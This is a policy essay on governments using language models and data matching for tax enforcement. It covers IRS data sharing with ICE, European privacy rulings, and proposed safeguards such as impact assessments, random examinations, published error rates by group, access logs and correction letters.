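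A duty to give reasons limits requests partly because writing them takes time, but ICE could use a language model to write 1.28 million different reasons. Just Security describes a similar danger with rules on how long agencies may keep intelligence data, where a model could write justifications much faster than officials could sensibly review them.

The September ruling concerns only a temporary order, and the case continues. In February, a federal judge in Massachusetts separately barred ICE from using the addresses, as Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Prohibits ICE Use of IRS Data in Immigration Enforcement* (2026) reports. The government has appealed. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the appeals judges repeatedly suggested the government's reading of the law could let it target almost anyone's returns. They have apparently not ruled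 yet.

In TIGTA's report, the IRS says ICE has confirmed that it won't use the addresses while the lawsuits continue. TIGTA also found that ICE had not fixed security problems the IRS identified in 2023 and had submitted no plan to fix them when it signed the agreement.

The federal government also merged records to expand SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, to cover citizens born in the United States and allow bulk searches. In June 2026 a federal court ordered the government to dismantle the expanded system, partly because it broke the Privacy Act, according to Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion*. But CREW's *Lawsuit challenges Trump administration’s illegal national citizenship database* reports that on September 25 the Supreme Court let the government keep using the system during the appeal.

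### Palantir's platform for criminal investigators

The IRS's criminal investigators already have a tool for joining records, Palantir's Lead and Case Analytics, though it isn't an LLM that screens everyone. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* describes contract documents that the watchdog group American Oversight obtained, and puts the cost so far at more than $130 million.

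The platform combines tax returns, health insurance data, bank statements and banks' reports to the Treasury about suspicious transactions. It can also link people through calls, texts, emails and internet addresses. This is useful in money-laundering cases, where suspects have usually tried to hide their connections. The same links would also show who a person's friends are and which groups that person belongs to.

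The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from October 2025 that the division had cut back its pursuit of tax cheats and turned to investigating "left-leaning groups". The contract documents describe what the software can do but not which searches agents have run, so they are not evidence that anyone has used the platform against political opponents.

### The tests European courts apply

In Europe, a person can usually challenge the combining of records itself. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference has a clear legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The GDPR also restricts the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for (purpose limitation) and requires authorities to collect no more than they need.

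The Dutch system SyRI is the closest of these cases to a model that reads everything. It looked for people likely to be committing fraud by linking up to 17 kinds of government data, including records of work, fines, taxes, housing, education, debts and benefits. Officials ran it only in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law breached Article 8. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to link data, but asked whether the law struck a fair balance between fraud control and privacy, and whether outsiders could check this. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and did not tell people that the system had analysed their data. No independent body reviewed each project in advance. The judges could not establish whether SyRI used machine learning. The government did not appeal.

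*SS SIA* (C-175/20) concerned the collection of data from a private company. In 2018 the Latvian tax authority told the operator of a classified advertising site to supply the price, chassis number and seller's phone number for every car advertised over about seven weeks. It also asked for a new list each month, with no end date.

In February 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that a tax authority must follow the GDPR when it makes such requests. It may ask for large amounts of data, but only what it needs for a specific purpose and for no longer than strictly necessary. It must also show that it couldn't have made a narrower request, for example by asking only about people who advertised many cars. An authority that wanted every trader's bank statements would have to explain why statements from the riskier trades were not enough.

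France passed a law allowing a three-year trial in which its tax and customs authorities could collect public posts from social networks and online marketplaces. Software might find, for example, a man who claimed to live abroad but kept posting photographs from Lyon. In December 2019 the Constitutional Council recognised that the trial could affect free expression as well as privacy, and asked whether the collection was necessary, suitable and proportionate for each offence.

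The Council allowed most of the trial because the law limited what officials could do. They could collect only what users had plainly made public themselves, could not use facial recognition, and had to delete irrelevant sensitive data within five days. But the Council struck out the use of posts against people who had ignored a formal demand to file a return. The tax authority already knew these people hadn't filed, so it didn't need their posts to find out.

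The European Court of Human Rights has become stricter about bank records. In *G.S.B. v. Switzerland* (2015), it let Switzerland give a UBS customer's account data to the US tax authorities, because the data were purely financial and the customer had been able to challenge the transfer in court beforehand. In January 2026, it ruled against Italy in *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy*, a case about two Italians whose banks had told them that the tax authority had asked for their records. Italian law gave officials almost unlimited discretion over whose accounts they examined and how much they took, and offered no effective independent review of whether they had a good reason.

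Under these rulings, a European authority might still be allowed to read every trader's statements. It would need a law setting out when and why it could do so, evidence that a narrower search would not work, and an independent reviewer with enough information to check the search. The passenger records ruling supports that reading, because it also allowed checks on everyone under strict conditions. An open-ended instruction to a language model to look for anything suspicious would have trouble meeting the first of the three requirements.

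### The dispute over checking everyone

Many supporters of universal checks begin by arguing for equal treatment. An employee can hide very little from the tax authority because her employer reports her wages, while a trader can hide a good deal, as the Danish audits showed. The employee can reasonably resent this.

A trader who banks all his takings would get closer scrutiny from a language model than one who keeps them in cash. Checking every return also doesn't make the choice of whom to audit fair, as the racial gap in IRS audits showed. Supporters can reply that these problems already exist and that more complete records would reduce some of them.

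Supporters can also argue that, with $539 billion of tax underreported each year, even a small improvement in collection would pay for the computing. Opponents can answer that officials must follow up the flags before collecting any money, and that less intrusive records might bring in much of the same tax. In 2021 the Treasury proposed that banks report the total money going into and out of most accounts each year. It estimated that this would raise about $460 billion over ten years. Congress dropped the plan after banks and many of their customers objected to the intrusion.

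Two totals reveal much less about a person than a list of payments, but they could also cause more false flags. The IRS would see that far more had gone into Reyes's account than he had declared, but not the repayments that suggest much of the difference was a loan. Full statements would explain more of the difference but intrude further on his privacy, so an authority that collects less data has to be willing to ask people about discrepancies.

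Some people argue that a machine intrudes less than an examiner does. The American judge Richard Posner made a similar argument about intelligence data in 2005, saying that a computer isn't sentient and that its sorting keeps people from reading most private messages. The argument has some force for Reyes. In an examination, he would hand a stranger a year of statements and explain why his sister sent him money. If a model read the same statements, found nothing and kept nothing, he would lose very little privacy.

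Posner's argument that a computer can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient assumes that no record of the machine's reading is kept. If the authority stores a summary of every file, officials can later search the summaries for other purposes. People also object to state surveillance because of what the state might do with the knowledge, and a computer that isn't sentient can still put their names on a list. The argument is therefore good when the authority checks files for a fixed question and deletes the results that show no problem, but it is weak when the authority keeps a permanent archive.

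Opponents also object that enforcement could work too well. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the company FairPlay, argues that legislators write broad laws on the assumption that most violations will go unpunished, so near-complete enforcement would punish people for ordinary behavior. Most American states, for example, require residents to pay "use tax" on purchases for which the seller charged no sales tax, and very few people do.

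Only some penalties are set on the assumption that enforcement will be loose. Someone who understates her tax by $1,000 would owe a 20% penalty, or $200, if caught, while someone who forgets to report a foreign bank account can face a penalty of up to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation.

| Chance of getting caught | Average cost of $1,000 understated | Average cost of the forgotten form |
|---|---|---|
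| 1% | $12 | $100 |
| 90% | $1,080 | $9,000 |

The 20% penalty is too low to make up for rare detection, because understating tax pays on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 83%. So better detection would arguably make the penalty work as intended. But the law allows the foreign account penalty even when all tax has been paid, and charging $9,000 each to thousands of people who forgot to report an account would be harsh.

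Supporters can reply that Congress should fix bad rules openly instead of leaving people to guess which ones officials ignore. That would be better, but people could receive tax bills long before Congress acted. An authority could reduce the harm by charging lower penalties for a fault the first time its model finds it.

Near-complete enforcement might also make compliance a constant chore, though Ohm (2025) predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI that can read rules and fill in forms will cut the cost of complying almost to nothing. He writes mainly about businesses, and he excludes the cost of changing what one does. An assistant could tell the electrician how to record her van's mileage, but she would still have to record it. Ohm also warns that low compliance costs could tempt governments to write rules that only machines can follow.

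Fear of surveillance can also change lawful behaviour. In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) worry that personalised legal warnings from the state discourage people from speaking and acting freely. Jonathon Penney had earlier found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% or more after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. The timing is consistent with fear of surveillance causing the drop, but doesn't prove it.

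Penney and Schneier would still accept automated enforcement in "benign government administration", and checking the arithmetic on a return seems to qualify. Reading bank statements fits that category less easily, because the statements show gifts to churches, political parties and abortion funds. A person who knew the tax authority read every line might give less, or give in cash.

Fear could also reduce tax revenue. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a US research group, estimates that undocumented immigrants paid $59.4 billion in federal taxes in 2022. If a tenth of that disappeared because people were afraid to file or moved to jobs that pay in cash, the government would lose about $5.9 billion, the amount the IRS's whole underreporter program assessed in fiscal 2025. In the ICE case, the trial judge found that the disclosures were likely to cause irreparable harm to the organisations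 suing and their members (*CTR v IRS Opinion*, 2025).

Supporters of data sharing say that this was a failure of one agreement. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* (2026) argues that the scandal was the neglect of confidentiality, and that agencies could share tax data through narrow, validated and auditable channels. The courts' intervention supports this view, since a 1976 law was enough to stop a policy the President wanted.

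But the IRS sent the 47,289 addresses in August 2025, and the first order blocking the sharing came in November. A court can forbid further use of the addresses, but it can't make officials forget them. A similar lapse would be much worse with a combined file of everyone's bank records. A later Congress could also authorise new uses of data that people had handed over under the old rules.

The last objection is that a government could use the system against its opponents. In 1972 Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred Democratic supporters to investigate. Walters locked it in a safe and did nothing. From 1969 to 1973 a unit inside the IRS also kept files on more than 11,000 activists and organisations, and it met less resistance.

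Supporters can argue that checking everyone is the best defence against this, and that it doesn't depend on one man's character, as Walters's refusal did. If the same model reads every return, nobody has to draw up a list of people to check, and a change in the rules leaves a record that an inspector can find.

This reply is weak because there are too few staff to examine every fault. Suppose the model found a real fault in 10% of returns, or 16 million, and officials could examine 500,000, about 3% of them. Whoever chose those cases could select political opponents and still have a genuine reason for each one. Since 1998, US law has made it a crime for the President and most other senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. It is less clear whether the law would cover an instruction to give more weight to donations to a certain kind of charity when choosing returns to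 audit.

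## Safeguards and what each would prevent

Rules on government AI control what a model looks for more than the law on requesting audits does, because these rules apply to the model and the officials who run it. US rules require IRS officials to presume that AI for selecting audits needs special care, while the EU keeps ordinary tax and customs systems out of one of its strictest categories for AI.

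### What the American rules require

The main US rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. The memorandum aims to speed up agencies' adoption of AI, which the federal chief information officer said "unnecessary bureaucracy" had slowed (White House, 2025). That aim can conflict with its requirement that agencies take extra care with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, privacy or access to government services.

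The IRS (2026) built the memorandum into its own AI policy that February. Its officials must presume that AI is high-impact if it "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit", or which parts of a return an audit covers. An LLM that flagged returns for examiners would clearly qualify. The project team would have to:

1. test the system before deployment,
2. write an impact assessment,
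3. monitor performance and possible harm,
4. train the staff who use the system,
5. provide extra human oversight,
6. offer consistent remedies or appeals,
7. consult users and the public.

The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible effects, and set a schedule for reassessing it. Specialists from several parts of the IRS review the assessment before a named official accepts the risk. If the system performs badly and nobody can fix it, the IRS must stop using it.

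There are several ways around these requirements. The official in charge can argue that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision, which is easier to claim if a person reviews every flag. An internal board has the final say on this. Pilots can skip some of the steps with permission. The Treasury's chief AI officer can waive a step that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must certify each year that the waiver is still necessary.

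The definition of AI leaves a bigger gap, because it excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud, so neither would have counted as AI. The policy also covers only the parts of a system that use or depend on AI. If an agency gave averaged incomes to an LLM and had it write the letters, the agency would have to test the letters but perhaps not the averaging.

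### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems used for certain "high-risk" purposes, including several in law enforcement. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data and design for human oversight, and public bodies must generally assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them.

Under Recital 59 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*, systems "specifically intended to be used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. This exception concerns only the law enforcement category, and the Act lists decisions about essential public benefits separately. A recital also doesn't bind courts by itself, though it helps them interpret the law.

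| What the system does | Is it high-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Screens returns for unpaid tax, for an ordinary assessment | Probably not |
| Selects freight for a check of the duty | Probably not |
| Profiles suspects for the authority's criminal investigators | Probably yes |
| Helps decide whether a parent keeps an essential benefit | Probably yes |

An authority often can't tell at first whether a mismatch is a mistake or a crime. If an ordinary check of Daniel Reyes's return later led to a prosecution, the flag would have served both administrative and criminal purposes. The authority could argue that it intended the system only for administrative work, and it might well win, since the exception depends on the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may address such cases, though only the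 courts can give a binding interpretation.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation has deferred them, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed purposes such as benefits and law enforcement. Until then, people in Europe will have to rely mainly on privacy law, including the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. For ordinary tax screening, they will have to do so after that date too.

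### Whether authorities follow the rules

The IRS can apply its policy only to AI systems it knows about. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries of the agency's AI inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. Criminal investigators had left out several contractors' tools that gather online information to build cases. They knew about the rules but didn't realise these tools were covered, and they planned to add seven more uses to the inventory.

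One entry covered a tool that began as a research project on selecting returns for audit. Two other business units later adopted it to choose audits. The IRS thought one entry was enough, but GAO wanted separate entries. GAO has the better argument, because a model that works well on one group of taxpayers may do badly on another.

The team that oversees AI at the IRS lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, in early 2025. It suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries and accepted some entries that listed little more than a name, a business unit and a contact. The IRS dropped its central reviews of AI uses in March 2025, though the 2026 policy restored independent review for high-impact uses. The agency agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations.

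The public can see only part of the inventory. The Treasury's latest published list includes 61 IRS uses, according to FedScoop. The IRS had marked another 65 in its internal inventory as sensitive or as research.

In September 2026 the IRS's inspector general issued a report that Targeted News Service lists as "Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices". Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI. The review also found no record of testing for four of the five uses it examined. Bracken reports that the research unit admitted better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made this a priority. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using "as of November 2026". OMB's deadline for the minimum practices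 was April 2026.

Auditors found similar gaps in Australia. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective". The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, and about three-quarters of its models lacked a completed data ethics assessment. None of these reviews was designed to measure how many taxpayers a model had wrongly flagged, and an agency without test records would have trouble working that out.

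### Independent testing

People who build a system tend to test for the mistakes they have already thought of. Outside testers are more likely to question an assumption that affects every case, such as Robodebt's income averaging. They would need access to the ordinary code around the model and to closed cases that have known answers and that the developers have never seen.

Amsterdam's experience shows why a small live trial is worth running too. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, the adjusted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications, so the city abandoned it. The city later gave MIT Technology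 Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw access to the model and its results, which they reported on in 2025.

The project cost roughly €500,000, much less than compensating thousands of people would. But a test's results no longer apply once the model changes. Under the IRS policy, project teams are to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features. Each notice should lead to another test.

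### Letting the model abstain

If a model has to label every return right or wrong, it will guess about the unclear ones. If it could label those "cannot tell" instead, the authority would then leave the return alone, ask the taxpayer a question or send the file to an official.

Many AI tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed a different scoring rule. A right answer would earn one point, an abstention would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. A tax or customs authority could use this rule to choose between models.

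Models can differ widely in how often they abstain. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered nearly as many correctly (22%) but got only 26% wrong, because it declined the other 52%. In the tax tests with logic programs, the combination that made no mistakes left more than half the cases unanswered.

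Abstention therefore takes staff time. If the model abstained on 1% of 160 million returns, it would leave 1.6 million files unresolved. Abstention could also create a new unfairness, because people with handwritten receipts or imperfect English would probably get "cannot tell" more often, and officials might start to treat that answer as a reason for suspicion. The authority should count abstentions by group and train staff to treat them as failures of the model.

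### Random control examinations

As in customs, a tax authority needs some random examinations to find the errors its model misses, but the sample can be fairly small. If 2% of unflagged returns have a serious fault, 2,500 random examinations would estimate that share to within about half a percentage point, 19 times out of 20. Measuring it that precisely for each of ten groups would take 25,000, about 5% of the examinations the IRS closes in a year. That is ambitious but not unrealistic, since the IRS conducted about 14,000 random examinations a year for 2010 to 2014.

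Examiners shouldn't know which cases were chosen at random or what score the model gave each one. Otherwise, they might look harder at the returns with high scores and find more faults there, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

The main drawback of random examinations is that they intrude on people who have given no reason for suspicion. In 1995 the IRS cancelled a planned round of them after budget cuts and complaints about the burden. An authority could make random examinations more acceptable by paying people for their time if it finds nothing wrong.

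Measuring errors helps only if the agency uses the results. In 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its models, and it still lists that recommendation as open.

### Published error rates by group

People cannot tell from their own files whether a model wrongly flags people like them more often than others. Researchers found the racial gap in IRS audits only by estimating taxpayers' race and comparing audit rates.

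An authority should publish several rates for each group, because a model can look fair on one and unfair on another. For example, a model might catch 80% of wrong returns and wrongly flag 2% of correct ones in both group A and group B. If wrong returns are more common in group A, a flagged return from group B is more likely to be correct.

| Per 100,000 returns | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
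| Returns with errors | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong returns flagged | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Correct returns flagged | 1,900 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 68% | 45% |

Honest people in the two groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag on someone in group B is much weaker evidence. Statisticians have proved that an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these rates when the groups' base rates differ. Somebody has to choose which gap matters most, and publishing the numbers lets outsiders question that choice.

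The calculations take little work once the authority has data from random examinations. There is also some evidence that publishing the results leads to changes. The IRS acknowledged the racial gap in audit rates within months of the first research paper on it and then cut the audits that caused most of the gap, though it had known for decades how it selected returns.

The IRS policy requires monitoring for harmful effects but doesn't require the agency to publish the results. It also includes a 2025 presidential order that directs developers not to build diversity, equity and inclusion "dogmas" into LLMs. The order shouldn't stop anyone from measuring a model's errors, since that doesn't change its answers, but it could make cautious officials reluctant to compare those errors across racial groups.

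### Purpose-limited queries and access logs

An authority whose model can read everyone's records could limit the model to approved questions, such as whether a trader's deposits exceed her declared sales without explanation. Software would give the model only the records needed for that question, and would delete the result if the model found no problem. Each use would leave a record of who asked, the exact question, the files the model read and the names it returned.

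Logging access to tax data would mainly deter snooping and make it harder for staff to use the data for political purposes. The IRS already logs access to returns. In 2022, GAO reported that the IRS had closed about 1,700 investigations of unauthorised access over ten years, and that a little more than a quarter had found a violation. The IRS has also used AI to monitor its own staff. One tool rates the risk of each user's activity in a data warehouse, and others flag unusual behaviour for officials to investigate.

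But a determined insider can work around a log. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, copied the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people and gave them to news organisations. According to prosecutors, he used broad searches to hide his real targets and uploaded the data to a private website to avoid the controls on large downloads. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. A rule allowing only approved questions would have made his broad searches harder, because he would have had to explain why he needed them.

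Logs also can't stop a disclosure that the agency's leaders have ordered, as with the addresses for ICE, or show what happens to data once another agency has it. Investigators limited to narrow questions will miss some schemes nobody thought to ask about. An authority could allow broader research on records without names and require a judge's approval to identify anyone.

### Human verification before any adverse step

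In Michigan, fraud accusations could be issued automatically, without anyone reading the file. Having a person verify each flag would prevent that, but the Indian tax orders showed that an official's signature offers little protection if the official doesn't check the sources.

Under a better procedure, the official would read the original records before seeing the model's conclusion, look for at least one source the model didn't use, and write down her own finding. Checking 1.6 million flags this way, at 20 minutes each, would take about 300 full-time staff. Settling the cases would take far more people, but this short check could remove many false flags before anyone received a letter.

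Human checking may get worse as the model gets better. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An official who sees one false flag in a hundred may similarly start to overlook them.

Airports deal with this problem by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how much they miss. Planted false flags could do the same for tax officials, as long as the authority removed them before anyone contacted a taxpayer. IRS policy already bans staff from using an AI system's output in government business without direct human review, but the IRS would need tests like these to find out how well staff review it.

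### A correction letter before a penalty

Most mistakes aren't fraud, and wider screening would find many of them. The authority could begin with a letter that identifies the line in question and shows where its figure came from. The taxpayer would then have time to explain or correct the return without a penalty, though she would still owe the tax and interest.

France has applied a similar principle since 2018. People who unintentionally break a rule for the first time can generally correct the mistake without a penalty, and the government has to prove bad faith to punish them.

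Letters can also bring in money. Kristina Bott and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 15,000 Norwegians who had probably misreported foreign income. Adding a moral appeal to the tax authority's letter nearly doubled the average foreign income they reported. But the Ecuadorian firms that received letters about missing revenue mostly raised their reported costs to match, so the authority should check the whole corrected return.

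Waiving penalties every time would be a mistake. Suppose someone hides $1,000 of tax and has a 60% chance of receiving a letter. If he then owes only the tax and some interest, cheating costs him an average of $600 plus the interest, compared with $1,000 if he reports honestly. The waiver should therefore apply only to the first error of a given kind, and not when the authority has separate evidence of fraud.

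The authority would also have to handle calls from people who receive letters. HMRC received almost one call for every child benefit claim it suspended. Letters that don't stop payments should cause less alarm, but even one call for every five letters would mean 320,000 calls for 1.6 million flags.

### No payment stopped before a reply

Stopping a payment harms an innocent family immediately, and an apology months later doesn't undo harm such as missed rent. An authority could instead keep paying until the person has replied or has clearly received its letter and ignored it. It should also try a second channel, such as a phone call, and treat returned mail as a sign of a wrong address rather than a refusal to answer.

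The British child benefit program gives a rough idea of what it would cost to wait for a reply before stopping payments. HMRC eventually found about 9,300 claimants ineligible. Paying each of them for four more weeks, at the then one-child rate of £26.05 a week, would have cost about £970,000, or £1.6 million if they all had two children. That is less than 3% of the £60 million HMRC expected to save, and HMRC could have recovered some of the extra payments. About 14,400 eligible families would have had a chance to reply before losing anything. The restarted program includes such a wait but hasn't run long enough to show how well the wait works.

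Tax refunds need an exception, because money sent to an identity thief is rarely recovered. US law already requires the IRS to hold every refund that includes the Earned Income Tax Credit until mid-February, which gives it time to compare the claims with employers' records. The delay applies to everyone who claims the credit and files early, so nobody is singled out for suspicion. When a refund is held because a model flagged it, a fixed limit of a few weeks would press the tax authority to find evidence or pay.

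### Expiry dates in the law

A government might start screening bank records to catch tax evasion and later use the screening for immigration or benefit checks. If the law authorising it expired after, say, four years, legislators would have to vote again to keep it. The law could require the authority to publish its error rates, the tax it had collected and every other use of the data six months before the vote. It should also say what happens to the records if the power lapses, because the lapse alone might not delete them.

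Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress repeatedly renewed the part of the Patriot Act that the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. But when the law came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program, Congress ended bulk collection. France's trial of collecting social media posts for tax enforcement also had an end date, but parliament extended it and let officials collect some posts visible only to people with an account.

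A deadline for renewing the program works best when voters and legislators have learned something new about it since the last vote. But a deadline may also make an agency hesitate to spend years building a system that could become illegal. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting deadlines only for the most intrusive powers, such as routine access to bank statements, and making ordinary matching of wages and interest permanent.
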